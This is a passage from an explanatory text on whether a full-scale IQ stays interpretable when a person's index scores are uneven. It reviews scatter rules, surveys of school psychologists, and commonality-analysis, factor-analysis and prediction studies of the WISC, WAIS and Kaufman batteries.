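Whether the full-scale IQ of the ten-year-old from the previous section, who scored 118 on verbal comprehension and 95 on processing speed, counts as interpretable depends on the rule. Suppose the child's other index scores are 108 for visual spatial ability, 106 for fluid reasoning and 100 for working memory, and the full-scale IQ is about 108. The two verbal subtest scores are 16 and 11, and the lowest of the seven subtest scores behind the full-scale IQ is 8. The percentages in the table are based, as before, on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between indexes.

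| Rule | What the examiner checks | Result for this child |
|---|---|---|
| 23-point limit | Highest index minus lowest: 23 | Do not interpret the full-scale IQ |
| GAI as a fallback | Verbal score is 10 to 12 points above the visual spatial and fluid reasoning scores | Interpret the GAI |
| 5-point limit inside an index | Verbal subtests: 16 − 11 = 5 | Do not interpret verbal comprehension |
| Base rate for the whole profile | 54% of people have a range this large | Interpret the full-scale IQ |
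| Base rate for one pair | Verbal comprehension is 18 points above working memory, as in 12% of people | Unusual at a 15% cut-off, ordinary at 10% |
| Italian limit for subtests | Highest minus lowest: 8, where 11 is rare | The full-scale IQ is unitary |
| Rely mainly on the overall score | No scatter check | Interpret the full-scale IQ |
| Rely on the indexes | No scatter check | Ignore the full-scale IQ |

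The last two rows come from general textbooks in Farmer and colleagues' review. Three of the seven textbooks tell clinicians to rely mostly on the overall score, and three discourage interpreting it at all, so whether a clinician interprets this child's overall score can depend on which textbook they follow.

The 23-point limit is also sensitive to small changes in scores. If the child had scored one point higher on processing speed, the full-scale IQ would have been interpretable. Because of measurement error, a child whose true gap is exactly 23 points would have an interpretable full-scale IQ on about half of all sittings.

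The two old limits can conflict when applied together. For example, a full-scale IQ can fail because the verbal comprehension score is high, even though that score is itself uninterpretable because its two subtests are 5 points apart. That also rules out the General Ability Index (GAI), which is partly based on the same subtests. The examiner is left with single subtest scores, the least reliable in the battery.

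More extreme profiles produce more agreement that the scores are scattered, but not about whether to interpret the full-scale IQ. If someone's index scores run from 130 down to 70, the gap far exceeds the 23-point limit and is rare by any base rate. Under the 2005 guide, the examiner would not interpret that person's full-scale IQ. Flanagan and Alfonso would keep it and add that it leaves out a great deal.

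### What examiners do with the number

An "uninterpretable" IQ usually still appears in the report. Grieve's students put the full-scale IQ in their opening table before they check for scatter, so the number stays there even if they decide not to rely on it. A sample report in *A New Normal for Psychological Evaluation Reports-Part 2* gives a girl named Riki a full-scale IQ of 92, with a range of 87 to 98, then states that it cannot be interpreted meaningfully because her five indexes vary so much. It offers the Nonverbal Index instead, which leaves out her lower verbal comprehension scores.

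Parents who read that report will still see the 92, with a narrow range around it that suggests careful measurement, and then a sentence that seems to withdraw it. Both parts can be true, because scatter doesn't make the 92 less precise and the warning is about what the number describes. Explaining this in the report would be clearer than simply calling the number meaningless.

It seems better to print the full-scale IQ with an explanation than to leave it out, even for examiners who don't want to base any conclusions on it. Leaving it out would protect readers who might take it too literally, but an examiner who retests the child three years later would want the earlier total for comparison, since it is much more stable than the gaps between scores.

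### How many psychologists follow such rules

Surveys suggest that American school psychologists commonly set aside the full-scale IQ because of scatter. In 2000, Pfeiffer and colleagues reported that 89% of those surveyed used index scores, subtest profiles or both to interpret the WISC-III, but that figure doesn't show how many rejected the total because of those profiles.

Farmer and colleagues summarise two later surveys that asked whether school psychologists interpret the overall score when there is scatter. In the first (Sotelo-Dynega and Dixon, 2014), 45% of 323 school psychologists disregarded the overall score when scatter was significant, and 1% never interpreted it. In the second, *How Do School Psychologists Interpret Intelligence Tests* (Kranzler, Maki and colleagues, 2020), about 80% of 1,317 school psychologists regularly interpreted the overall score, but about 62% did not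 when there was scatter. The 80% and 62% figures are compatible because the same person can interpret the overall score for most children and disregard it for those with uneven scores.

The rise from 45% to 62% may not be a trend. Farmer and colleagues point out that the later survey asked about identifying specific learning disabilities, such as dyslexia, while the earlier one asked about interpretation in general. Psychologists looking for a learning disability have more reason to care about an uneven profile. Respondents could also have defined "scatter" differently, some as a 23-point range and others as any significant gap. Orsini and colleagues estimate that 44% of American children exceeded the 23-point limit on the WISC-IV. If the 62% all used that limit, they would set aside the full-scale IQ of about 27% of the children tested in their profession. With a looser definition, the share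 would be higher.

Training helps explain why the practice lasts. In the 2014 survey, two-thirds of the psychologists said they used strategies from their graduate courses and from test manuals. Lockwood and Farmer later surveyed 127 people who teach intelligence testing to school psychologists, and about 39% taught Kaufman's framework. Grieve's course slides from September 2020 still included the 23-point limit, three years after Flanagan and Alfonso abandoned it for children, though his course used the guide to the adult battery, which had its own version of the rule.

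### The case for withholding the number

Clinicians who set the full-scale IQ aside worry that an average can hide both a disability and a talent. Suppose a child scores 120 on verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning but 80 on working memory and processing speed. On any one of these indexes, about 9% of children score 120 or higher and about 9% score 80 or lower. Six of the ten subtests behind the WISC-IV's full-scale IQ came from the two stronger areas, so the total is about 105 if each subtest score is as far from average as its index score and the subtests correlate at 0.5. A teacher who sees only that number would expect a slightly above-average pupil and might blame the child's slow written work on laziness.

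The full-scale IQ can also affect whether a child gets special education. Saklofske and colleagues note that many school districts required a gap between a child's ability and achievement before offering it. Suppose this child scores 90 in reading and the district requires a 22-point gap. The gap is only 15 points if the district uses the full-scale IQ of 105, so the child doesn't qualify, but it would be 30 points if the district used the verbal and reasoning scores. The weak working memory and processing speed that may be contributing to the reading problem have also lowered the full-scale IQ enough to bring the gap below the district's requirement.

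This is a flaw in such eligibility rules, and the publisher developed the GAI largely because of it. In the American clinical samples, more than 70% of children with reading disorders, alone or with certain other learning problems, had a full-scale IQ below their GAI. Roughly half of children in an ordinary sample would too, because both scores average 100, so the pattern is more common among children with these disorders but far from specific to them. Even so, Canivez (2010), in a review of the WAIS-IV, accepts that the GAI may be useful when working memory and processing speed unduly influence the full-scale IQ.

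Farmer and colleagues describe disregarding the overall score because of scatter as a "low-value practice", meaning one that lacks evidence, does harm, is no longer needed or is less effective than an available alternative. They think direct measures, such as short, repeated reading tests, help a struggling pupil more than close analysis of the IQ profile. This is a strong point for the child in the example, whose reading score of 90 already shows where help might be needed. A district could offer that help without any ability score.

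The example supports reporting the index scores next to the total, but it doesn't by itself support removing the total, since a report can state that the full-scale IQ is 105 and that it combines two strengths with two weaknesses. Withholding the number makes sense if readers would otherwise ignore the rest of the report, which is plausible in a busy school office. Comparing what teachers and parents conclude from reports with and without the number would test this. A stronger justification would be that a full-scale IQ of 105 measures something different in a child with uneven scores than in one with even scores, or that it predicts the uneven child's school performance less accurately.

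## Whether the same IQ means the same thing for flat and uneven profiles

Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2002) concluded in *IQ interpretation for children with flat and variable test profiles* that the full-scale IQ measures general ability in children with even scores but may not in children with uneven ones. Critics replied that commonality analysis, the statistical method behind this conclusion, can't support it. Readers can check most of the critics' case with arithmetic.

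### Splitting a total into shared and unique parts

The method came out of a dispute over regression, the standard technique for predicting one score from others. Glutting and colleagues (1997) predicted school achievement from the WISC-III, the 1991 edition of the children's battery. They entered the FSIQ first, and the index scores added little. Hale, Fiorello and others (2001) entered the index scores first, and the FSIQ added little. The FSIQ and the indexes come largely from the same subtests, so whichever is entered first accounts for the variation in achievement that both can predict.

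Commonality analysis does not depend on the order in which predictors are entered. Researchers run the regression with every possible combination of predictors, then subtract to find how much of the variation in the outcome only one predictor can explain and how much several predictors could explain equally well.

Suppose a total gives equal weight to two indexes that correlate at 0.5. Each index then correlates at 0.87 with the total, so on its own it explains 75% of the variation in the total (0.87 squared). The two together explain 100%, because they make up the total. The rest is subtraction:

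unique to index A = 100% − 75% (what B explains alone) = 25%

unique to index B = 100% − 75% (what A explains alone) = 25%

shared = 75% + 75% − 100% = 50%

For two equally weighted indexes, the shared percentage always equals their correlation, so it would be 90% if they correlated at 0.9 and 20% if they correlated at 0.2. With more indexes the calculation is longer, but the result still depends only on the weights and the correlations between the indexes. Four indexes produce 15 parts: four unique ones, six shared by two indexes, four shared by three and one shared by all four.

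### What Fiorello and colleagues found

Fiorello and colleagues used this method to predict the FSIQ itself from the four WISC-III indexes: verbal comprehension, perceptual organisation, freedom from distractibility (roughly, attention and working memory) and processing speed. Their main sample came from children who took both the WISC-III and an achievement test when the publisher collected norms. They excluded anyone with an FSIQ below 80 or above 120, to keep out children with intellectual disabilities and gifted children, which left 873 children aged 6 to 17.

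A child's profile counted as uneven if any two of the four index scores differed significantly at the 5% level. By this rule, 707 children (81%) had uneven profiles and 166 had flat ones. The average FSIQ was 100.2 in both groups. For comparison, Fiorello and colleagues also analysed two small clinical groups from the test manual, one of children with learning disabilities and one of children with ADHD.

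| Group | Children | Part of FSIQ variance unique to single indexes | Part shared by all four indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat profiles | 166 | 9% | 64% |
| Uneven profiles | 707 | 61% | 2% |
| Learning disabilities | 47 | 58% | 3% |
| ADHD | 51 | 47% | 2% |

Variance shared by two or more indexes made up 89% of the total in the flat group and 36% in the uneven group. Most of the unique variance in the uneven group came from verbal comprehension (31%) and perceptual organisation (27%). This is unsurprising, because eight of the ten subtests used to calculate the WISC-III's FSIQ belong to these two indexes.

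Fiorello and colleagues labelled the FSIQ variance shared by all four indexes "g" in their tables. If that label is right, general ability accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance among children with flat profiles and almost none among children with uneven ones. They concluded that the FSIQ may not adequately represent global intellectual functioning in about four fifths of typical children.

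Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Intelligence Test Results for Children with Disabilities*, repeated the analysis with 128 children with learning disabilities, 71 with ADHD and 29 with traumatic brain injuries. They again measured global ability as the variance shared by all the indexes and found it largely absent. Slaughter reports 1.7% for learning disabilities, 2.4% for ADHD and 2.7% for brain injuries. Fiorello and colleagues recommended interpreting each child's separate abilities.

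### Why the unique parts can be general ability

W. Joel Schneider showed in a 2008 article, *Playing Statistical Ouija Board with Commonality Analysis*, that the unique parts can consist entirely of the general factor, g. The word "unique" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that each part reflects a separate ability, such as verbal skill with g removed.

Suppose that half of the variation in each of two indexes comes from g, and the other half from things the indexes don't share, such as error or a narrow skill. The indexes then correlate at 0.5. If we use them to predict g itself instead of the FSIQ, each index alone explains 50% of the variation in g, and the two together explain 67%. Each index therefore explains 17% that the other doesn't, and the remaining 33% is shared. Half of the explained variation is "unique", but all of it is variation in g, because g is the only thing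 the regression predicts.

Two imprecise thermometers outside the same window have different errors, so using both gives a better estimate of the temperature than using the first alone. What the second thermometer adds is still information about the temperature.

The variance that all four indexes share is also a poor measure of how much g contributes to the total. If four equally weighted indexes correlate at 0.5 because of g alone, g accounts for 80% of the variance in their total. In a commonality analysis, though, only 25% of that variance is shared by all four indexes, and another 25% is unique to individual indexes. If the correlations are 0.2, g still accounts for half the variance in the total, but the part that all four share falls to 3%. The 2% and 3% in the table are therefore compatible with a total that measures g moderately well.

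### What sorting by scatter does to the correlations

Most of the large difference between the flat and uneven groups results from how Fiorello and colleagues chose the children.

The correlation between two scores depends on how much people vary in their overall level compared with how much their two scores differ from each other. If the scores have the same standard deviation, the relationship is

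r = (variance of the sum − variance of the gap) / (variance of the sum + variance of the gap)

For two indexes that correlate at 0.5, the variance of the sum is 675 and the variance of the gap is 225, so the formula gives 450/900, or 0.5. If we split people at a gap of 13 points and the scores are normally distributed, the variance of the sum is still 675 in both groups, because the size of the gap is unrelated to a person's overall level. Among the 61% of people with smaller gaps, the variance of the gap is about 51 and the correlation is 0.86. Among the 39% with larger gaps, the variance of the gap is about 502 and the correlation is 0.15.

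Sorting people by scatter doesn't change their abilities, and the same general factor still influences everyone's scores to the same degree. But the sorting guarantees that a commonality analysis will find different amounts of shared variance in the two groups, here 86% in one and 15% in the other.

Jason Dana and Robyn Dawes commented on the 2007 study in the same issue of the journal. According to Slaughter, they objected that it excluded children with FSIQs below 80 or above 120, as Fiorello and colleagues had done in 2002. They also asked why the study used commonality analysis instead of a more standard way to examine a test's structure, such as factor analysis.

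The exclusion lowers the correlations because it removes people with very high or very low FSIQs, which reduces the variation in overall level without reducing the variation in the gaps between scores. In a normal distribution, it cuts the variance of the FSIQ by more than half and lowers the standard deviation from 15 to about 10. In the 2002 data, the standard deviation was 10.8 in the flat group and 10.3 in the uneven group.

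A made-up population shows how much of the 2002 result these two choices can produce. Suppose that four indexes correlate at 0.5 because of g alone and count equally towards the total, and that a gap of 13 points or more between any two is significant. About 18% of people then have a flat profile, close to the 19% that Fiorello and colleagues found. The first five rows of the table come from this calculation, and the last two are Fiorello and colleagues' results.

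| Group | Average correlation between indexes | Unique to single indexes | Shared by all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up population, everyone | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| Flat profiles | 0.87 | 5% | 77% |
| Uneven profiles | 0.45 | 29% | 20% |
| Flat profiles, total from 80 to 120 | 0.75 | 10% | 58% |
| Uneven profiles, total from 80 to 120 | 0.20 | 57% | 3% |
| Fiorello and colleagues, flat profiles | not given | 9% | 64% |
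| Fiorello and colleagues, uneven profiles | not given | 61% | 2% |

The figures from the made-up population come close to the real ones, even though the total measures g equally well for everyone in that population. Anyone there with a total of 100 has the same expected level of g, with the same margin of error, whether their scores are flat or uneven. Sorting people by scatter accounts for most of the result in the flat group but little of it in the uneven group, because four fifths of people count as uneven. The limit on the FSIQ matters more in the uneven group.

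The calculation shows that the 2002 result would have looked much the same even if the FSIQ measured g equally well in all children, so the result isn't evidence against the FSIQ. The calculation doesn't prove that the FSIQ does measure g equally well, and it is simpler than the real test, which gave more weight to verbal comprehension and perceptual organisation.

The children with disabilities are a harder case, because Fiorello and colleagues grouped them by diagnosis and not by scatter. Diagnosis may still have narrowed the range of FSIQs, since schools usually try to distinguish a learning disability from low overall ability. The samples were also small, and 29 children with brain injuries are too few for a reliable analysis with 15 parts. But if indexes correlate at only 0.2 among children with disabilities, and not because of how researchers selected them, g would account for about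 50% of the variance in an equally weighted total instead of 80%. That would be a real loss, and commonality analysis can neither establish it nor rule it out.

### Testing whether the general factor survives scatter

According to Slaughter, M. H. Daniel's 2007 commentary used factor analysis to compare groups with flat and scattered profiles, and found that the full-scale IQ remained a valid estimate of global ability in both. Factor analysis, the technique Dana and Dawes preferred, looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many subtests.

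Ryan McGill (2016) ran a larger test with a different battery, the Kaufman Assessment Battery for Children. He analysed 1,209 children from its norm group whose highest and lowest index scores were at least 23 points apart, the old limit from the Wechsler guides. He still found the battery's five broad abilities, and g still accounted for more of the variance than any one of them. Slaughter took the same approach with the WAIS-IV, using 1,211 mostly college-age people assessed by a university clinic. In the 616 with significant scatter, she found the four expected abilities, and g again accounted for the most variance.

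These studies also sorted people by scatter, which lowered the correlations in their scattered groups and made the general factor look weaker than it is. Finding it anyway is fairly good evidence that it is there. The size of its share is less informative, for the same reason that the percentages from commonality analysis are. Accounting for more than any single broad ability does not show much either, because a general factor could do that and still account for less than the four or five broad abilities combined.

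Ayoub (2020), in a dissertation that Slaughter summarises, asked a more precise question using measurement invariance testing, which checks whether the same statistical model fits two groups, including how strongly each ability affects each score. If it does, researchers can treat the scores as measuring the same abilities in both. Ayoub compared children with scattered scores from the Kaufman norm group with a mixed group from the battery's later update and found that the five-ability structure held in both. The mixed group also included many children with scattered scores, which makes a difference harder to detect than in a comparison with flat profiles. The first group came from the same norm group that McGill used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

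Researchers are still studying this question. *Construct Validity of IQ in the Presence of Scatter* (2026) also uses measurement invariance. It starts from the premise that practitioners still learn to distrust the FSIQ of a scattered profile, despite a lack of empirical support for doing so.

One legitimate concern remains after all these tests. The direction of a gap can matter even if its size does not, because some abilities reflect g more strongly than others. Suppose one index correlates at 0.8 with g and another at 0.5. A child who scores 120 on the first index and 80 on the second has a total of 100, but the best estimate of that child's g is 110. A child with the same two scores the other way round also has a total of 100, but the best estimate is 90. As an estimate of g, the FSIQ is therefore too low for the first child and too high for the second. Weighting the scores better would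 correct this, whereas discarding the total whenever the gap is large would lose the information that distinguishes the two children.

### Estimating a level and describing a person

Hale, Fiorello and colleagues replied to the critics in *Is the Demise of IQ Interpretation Justified?* (2007), which appeared in the same issue as Dana and Dawes's comment. Daniel's commentary appeared later that year and Schneider's in 2008, so the reply could not address either. Hale and colleagues made both statistical and clinical arguments. They wanted testing to be meaningful for individual children and thought the argument over global intelligence had become academic rhetoric. For children with disabilities and uneven profiles, they defended idiographic interpretation, which means working out what a particular child's pattern of scores implies for that child.

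They also wrote that practitioners would value intellectual assessment again if they moved beyond global IQ and if somebody established objective methods for interpreting individual profiles. The second condition is hard to meet. In the retest studies described earlier, the gaps within a profile changed a great deal over two or three years, so an objective method would first have to separate lasting gaps from passing ones.

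Some gaps do seem to reflect something real about a child. Fiorello and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study by Riccio and Hynd (2000) in which children with a smaller left planum temporale, an area associated with language comprehension, scored more than 15 points higher on perceptual organisation than on verbal comprehension.

The two sides were partly arguing about different uses of the FSIQ. The critics asked whether it correctly estimates a child's general level. Hale and Fiorello cared most about whether it helps a teacher or doctor understand the child, but they tried to settle that with evidence about the general level. An FSIQ can estimate that level correctly and still be a poor description of the child.

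If the five indexes correlate at 0.5 only because of g and count equally toward the total, the total estimates g equally well for the person who scores 100 on every index and the one whose scores range from 70 to 130. For both, the best estimate is 100 and the 95% range is 88 to 112. This range is wider than the margin for measurement error because the total also reflects abilities other than g.

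The same full-scale IQ describes the person with the even profile better than the person with the uneven one. Using it to guess each index score would give the right answer every time for the even person. For the uneven person, the guesses would miss by 18 points on average and by 30 for the strongest and weakest abilities.

Fiorello and colleagues came close to this distinction in 2002, when they wrote that if the FSIQ can only be interpreted for children without significant variability, it is "simply an ability summary" and may not reflect an underlying construct of intelligence. They meant this as a criticism, and feared that reporting the FSIQ regardless of variability encourages people to treat intelligence as a thing that the test has located. But a summary can accurately estimate a person's general level without describing the person fully, just as a household's average monthly spending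 can be correct without showing that it spends much more in December.

The distinction affects what an examiner can write in a report. To write that "the full-scale IQ is not a valid measure of this child's overall ability," the examiner needs evidence that the total misses the child's general level, and scatter alone isn't enough. An examiner can write that "the full-scale IQ does not describe this child's abilities well" from the index scores alone, provided the gaps between them are larger than error would produce. Neither statement settles how well the IQ predicts the child's results at school, which researchers have tested separately by comparing children with flat and uneven profiles.

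## Whether an uneven profile makes the IQ predict worse

Hale and Fiorello's 2004 handbook of school neuropsychology advises psychologists never to report an IQ when the subtests or factors behind it vary significantly. One possible reason is that IQ predicts school achievement poorly for children with uneven profiles. Researchers have tested this by giving people an intelligence battery and an achievement test, then comparing how well IQ predicts achievement for people with flat and uneven profiles. In most of these studies it predicted about as well for both groups, but the most detailed figures, from adults, are less favourable to the IQ.

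### What worse prediction would look like

The standard test is a regression equation with two extra terms for scatter. The researcher codes a flat profile as S = 0 and an uneven one as S = 1, and fits

achievement = a + b × FSIQ + c × S + d × (FSIQ × S)

where the FSIQ is the distance from the sample's average. For flat profiles the last two terms vanish, which leaves a line with height a and slope b. For uneven profiles the height is a + c and the slope is b + d. The coefficient c is therefore the number of points by which uneven children do better or worse than flat children with an average IQ. The coefficient d, called the interaction, is the change in what each IQ point is worth.

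Suppose a is 100 and b is 0.6. A child with a flat profile then has an expected achievement score of 88 if their FSIQ is 80, and 112 if it is 120. If scatter halved the increase in expected score per IQ point, d would be −0.3, and children with uneven profiles and the same two IQs would have expected scores of 94 and 106. If scatter stopped the IQ from predicting achievement at all, d would be −0.6, and every child with an uneven profile would have an expected score of 100, whatever their IQ. Anyone who calls these children's IQs meaningless is predicting something close to this last result.

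A nonzero c would be a milder problem. If c were −4, children with uneven profiles would do four points worse than their IQs predict, and a psychologist could correct for that and keep using the score.

### Children matched on their IQ

Watkins, Glutting and Lei (2007), in *Validity of the full-scale IQ when there is significant variability*, ran this test on three samples. These were 412 children who took the WISC-III and the Wechsler achievement test when the publisher linked the two, 460 children in special education, and 136 children who took the next editions of both tests. A profile counted as uneven if its factor scores differed significantly. Each sample contained flat and uneven groups matched on FSIQ, age, gender and race or ethnicity, and in the special education sample also on type of disability.

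In all three samples, the FSIQ predicted reading and mathematics scores. Neither scatter nor its interaction with the FSIQ improved the prediction by a statistically significant amount, so there was no evidence that c or d differed from zero. The special education result matters most because Fiorello and colleagues had argued that the IQ fails above all in children with disabilities.

The strength of a null result depends on how small a difference the samples could have detected. If the slope for children with flat profiles is 0.6 and IQ and achievement have the same spread, two groups of 206 children have an 80% chance of revealing a difference in slope of about 0.22. Two groups of 68, as in the smallest sample, would need a difference of about 0.38 for the same chance. A study of either size would almost certainly have shown a difference if IQ did not predict achievement at all for children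 with uneven profiles. But with 206 in each group, it would have missed a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 about three times out of four. The results therefore rule out the handbook's strong claim but not a modest loss of predictive power.

These studies also provide little evidence about extreme profiles. Significant gaps are common: Fiorello and colleagues counted 81% of typical children as uneven under a similar rule. If the four indexes correlate at 0.5, only about one in twenty uneven children has a gap of 40 points or more between the highest and lowest scores. That would be about nine of the 206 uneven children in the first sample and three of the 68 in the last, too few to show whether the IQ predicts poorly when gaps are that large.

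Freberg, Vandiver, Watkins and Canivez (2008) tested prediction over a longer interval, using archived records of pupils aged 6 to 13 whom schools had evaluated for special education twice, about three years apart. They matched pupils with flat and uneven profiles on disability, FSIQ, age, sex and ethnicity, and used WISC-III scores from the first evaluation to predict achievement at the second. The FSIQ was still a valid predictor when the factor scores differed significantly.

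This is closer to how schools use an IQ, to judge what a child will need in the years ahead. It also fits the retest studies described earlier, in which gaps within a profile faded over two or three years while the FSIQ stayed fairly stable. A gap that has mostly disappeared by the second evaluation can't distort a forecast much. But the sample leaves out pupils who were never reevaluated, and some of them may have caught up.

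### Rare gaps and another battery

Statistically significant gaps between scores are common, so these studies may have included too few children with unusually uneven profiles. Kotz, Watkins and McDermott (2008) looked at gaps that were both significant and rare, using the Differential Ability Scales, whose overall score is called General Conceptual Ability. According to Slaughter, they replicated the earlier result. That weakens the concern, although a study limited to rare gaps has fewer children to draw on and therefore less statistical power.

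*Invalidating the Full Scale IQ Score* (McGill, 2016) also tested prediction in the 1,209 children from the Kaufman norm group with gaps of 23 points or more, using the battery's companion achievement test. A 2005 guide to the battery told examiners not to interpret the overall score in such cases. Strictly following that advice would have meant discarding the overall scores of about 60% of the 2,025 children and adolescents in the sample.

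Among these 1,209 people, the general factor accounted for about 30% of the total variance in subtest scores and 50% to 60% of the variance the subtests shared. Of the five broad abilities, short-term memory accounted for the most, at most 9% of the total. In regressions predicting reading, mathematics and written language, the overall score had large effects and the five broad scores added little, except that crystallised ability (roughly knowledge and vocabulary) added 9% to the prediction of reading among the teenagers.

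McGill's regressions show that the overall score predicts well despite scatter. Because he analysed only children with scattered scores, we can't tell from them whether it predicts as well as it would without scatter.

Kaufman and colleagues dropped the 23-point limit partly because Arturo Orsini had e-mailed Kaufman in January 2014 with his analyses of how common such gaps are. That is a good reason to drop it, but a gap can be common and still make the IQ a worse predictor.

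### Adults at a university clinic

Slaughter gives the fullest figures, from her WAIS-IV study of 1,211 mostly college-age people. They came to the clinic between 2009 and 2020 to find out whether they qualified for disability services, and more than 90% received at least one diagnosis, most often ADHD or a learning disorder. She compared the 616 people whose indexes were at least 23 points apart with the other 595, the flat group.

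The general factor was much weaker in the uneven group, where it accounted for 29% of the total variance in subtest scores, compared with 53% in the flat group. For Coding, a timed symbol-copying task, it accounted for less than 9% of the variance in the uneven group and 49% in the flat group. Omega-hierarchical, which estimates how much of the variation in a total score comes from the general factor, was .70 for uneven profiles and .91 for flat ones. Slaughter calls .70 sufficient for interpretation, although her own benchmarks are .50 as the minimum and .75 as the preferred level.

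Some of this decline is inevitable, because sorting people by scatter lowers the correlations between their scores. But it still changes which scores are worth interpreting. In the flat group, the indexes measured almost nothing reliably beyond the general factor (omega between .02 and .11). In the uneven group, omega reached .68 for processing speed, nearly as high as for the total score, and .48 for verbal comprehension. The four broad abilities together accounted for 33% of the total variance, slightly more than the general factor did.

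Slaughter predicted four Woodcock-Johnson achievement scores. Basic reading covers recognising words and sounding out made-up ones, and academic fluency covers easy reading, writing and arithmetic under time pressure. She entered the FSIQ as a predictor first, then the four index scores. The table gives the share of variance in each achievement score that they explained.

| Achievement score | FSIQ alone, flat | FSIQ alone, uneven | Added by the four indexes, flat | Added by the four indexes, uneven |
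|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic fluency | 45% | 35% | 9% | 23% |
| Basic reading | 32% | 32% | 7% | 14% |
| Basic writing | 26% | 29% | 13% | 21% |
| Maths calculation | 47% | 37% | 5% | 16% |

The FSIQ predicted reading and writing about as well in both groups. It did worse for people with uneven profiles on fluency and maths, where the share of variance it explained fell by ten percentage points. But 35% of the variance is still a correlation of about 0.59, which few other single measures could match. The FSIQ was the strongest single predictor in both groups. Slaughter interprets the results as a reason to keep it, and the table supports her on that point.

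Her dismissal of the index scores is less convincing. She writes that individual index scores contributed trivial amounts beyond the FSIQ, and in the uneven group no single index added more than 2.4%. But these figures measure what an index adds after the FSIQ and the other three indexes are in the equation. The WAIS-IV computes its FSIQ from the same ten subtests as its four indexes, so the FSIQ and any three indexes almost exactly determine the fourth, which then has almost nothing to add. The same overlap could explain some of McGill's small increments, since the Kaufman total also comes from the subtests that make up its five scales.

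The joint contribution is the better guide, and it ranged from 14% to 23% in the uneven group. In a 2013 study of the WAIS-IV by Canivez, which did not separate people by scatter, the indexes together added 1% to 10% to the prediction of one edition of the Wechsler achievement test and 5% to 12% for the next.

Slaughter ran separate regressions for the two groups and did not test the interaction, but her means, standard deviations and percentages are enough for a rough version. These are the estimated slopes, in achievement points per IQ point, and the expected achievement scores of someone with an FSIQ of 100:

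| Achievement score | Slope, flat | Slope, uneven | Expected score at FSIQ 100, flat | Expected score at FSIQ 100, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic fluency | 0.70 | 0.66 | 96 | 93 |
| Basic reading | 0.51 | 0.58 | 94 | 95 |
| Basic writing | 0.46 | 0.62 | 99 | 98 |
| Maths calculation | 0.79 | 0.73 | 97 | 93 |

The slopes don't support the idea that an IQ point predicts a smaller increase in scores for people with uneven profiles. Two slopes are slightly lower in the uneven group, by amounts that chance could easily produce, and two are higher. The largest difference, for writing, is in the opposite direction from the handbook's claim, but it is also the least certain because fewer than half of the participants had a writing score.

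At the same IQ, people with uneven profiles scored on average about three points lower on fluency and nearly four points lower on maths. These differences are too large to be due to chance in groups of this size. So c in the regression equation is not zero here, whereas Watkins, Glutting and Lei found no such effect in children.

The direction of the gaps probably explains the difference. In the clinic's uneven group, verbal comprehension averaged 112 and processing speed 91, so most of the gaps ran the same way. Six of the ten FSIQ subtests measured verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning, which raised the total, but timed arithmetic and writing depend more on speed. In a sample of schoolchildren, some gaps would favour verbal comprehension and others processing speed, so the errors would tend to cancel. Referral may also have contributed, because students with strong vocabularies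 seldom seek disability services unless something else is going badly. The clinic would therefore see few uneven people whose schoolwork matched their IQ.

### Why the index scores add more when they diverge

Ryan McGill found a similar pattern in his 2013 dissertation on the Woodcock-Johnson III, three years before his Kaufman study. It is the main contrary result among the studies Slaughter reviews. Where scatter was present, the overall score explained 39% to 60% of the variance in achievement, and the factor scores added 3% to 33%. They added more as scatter increased, particularly for reading. McGill still advised against discarding the overall score.

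The gap between two indexes can add more to the prediction of achievement among children with larger gaps, even if the indexes relate to achievement in the same way for every child. Suppose that a school test score depends on two indexes, with weights of 0.6 and 0.1 for every child. The indexes correlate at 0.5 and count equally towards the total. Among children with gaps of less than 13 points, the total explains 39% of the variance in achievement and the gap adds 1.5%. Among children with larger gaps, the total explains 34% and the gap adds 13%.

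The same equation produced both sets of figures. The total captures most of the information in two index scores when they are nearly equal, but it leaves out a large difference that affects the result when they are far apart. The extra contribution of index scores in uneven groups is therefore both expected and real.

In this made-up population the interaction test shows no effect, because c and d are both zero. Children with an FSIQ of 100 have an average achievement score of 100, whether their profiles are flat or uneven. But the direction of a gap matters, as it does for estimates of g. With an FSIQ of 100, a child who scores 120 on the first ability and 80 on the second has an expected achievement score of 110, and a child with the reverse scores has an expected score of 90. Predicting 100 for both is therefore right on average but off by ten points for each child.

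A significant interaction means that the line for uneven children has a different slope. It does not show whether individual children lie further from the line, which is what a clinician assessing one child most needs to know. That requires comparing the size of the errors in the two groups, which Slaughter's tables also allow. The figures below are the standard deviations of the errors, in achievement points. About a third of people score more than one standard deviation above or below their prediction.

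| Achievement score | Flat, from FSIQ | Uneven, from FSIQ | Uneven, from FSIQ and four indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic fluency | 9.7 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Basic reading | 9.4 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| Basic writing | 9.8 | 12.1 | 10.2 |
| Maths calculation | 10.7 | 11.9 | 10.3 |

Predictions from the full-scale IQ (FSIQ) are off by one to two points more for people with uneven profiles than for people with flat ones, and the errors are already large. A forecast of one person's fluency with a margin of 19 points either way deserves little weight, and a margin of 22 points is not much worse. Adding the index scores reduces the errors for uneven people to about the same level as those from the FSIQ alone for flat people.

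This favours a different remedy from the handbook's. A psychologist who drops the FSIQ but keeps all four WAIS-IV indexes loses almost no predictive information, because the FSIQ can be closely estimated from the indexes. Replacing the FSIQ with a single index is riskier, because it discards the information in the other three. The simplest course is to keep the FSIQ and report the indexes as well when they are far apart. No cut-off is needed, because the indexes become more useful gradually as the gaps widen.

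Index scores may improve a forecast of a pupil's arithmetic without helping anyone teach her arithmetic better. Slaughter cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Burns and colleagues, who found mostly small effects for academic interventions that teachers had based on cognitive scores. They concluded that measures of cognitive ability have little or no use in planning reading and mathematics interventions.

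### Outcomes other than achievement tests

All of these studies used IQ to predict scores on standardised achievement tests. Like IQ tests, these are given by an examiner in a quiet room and scored against a norm table. Some of the content also overlaps, since vocabulary and general knowledge help with both. None of the studies looked at grades, exam passes, jobs or the ability to live independently. The evidence on scatter and prediction is therefore of little use to courts and benefit agencies, which care about everyday functioning.

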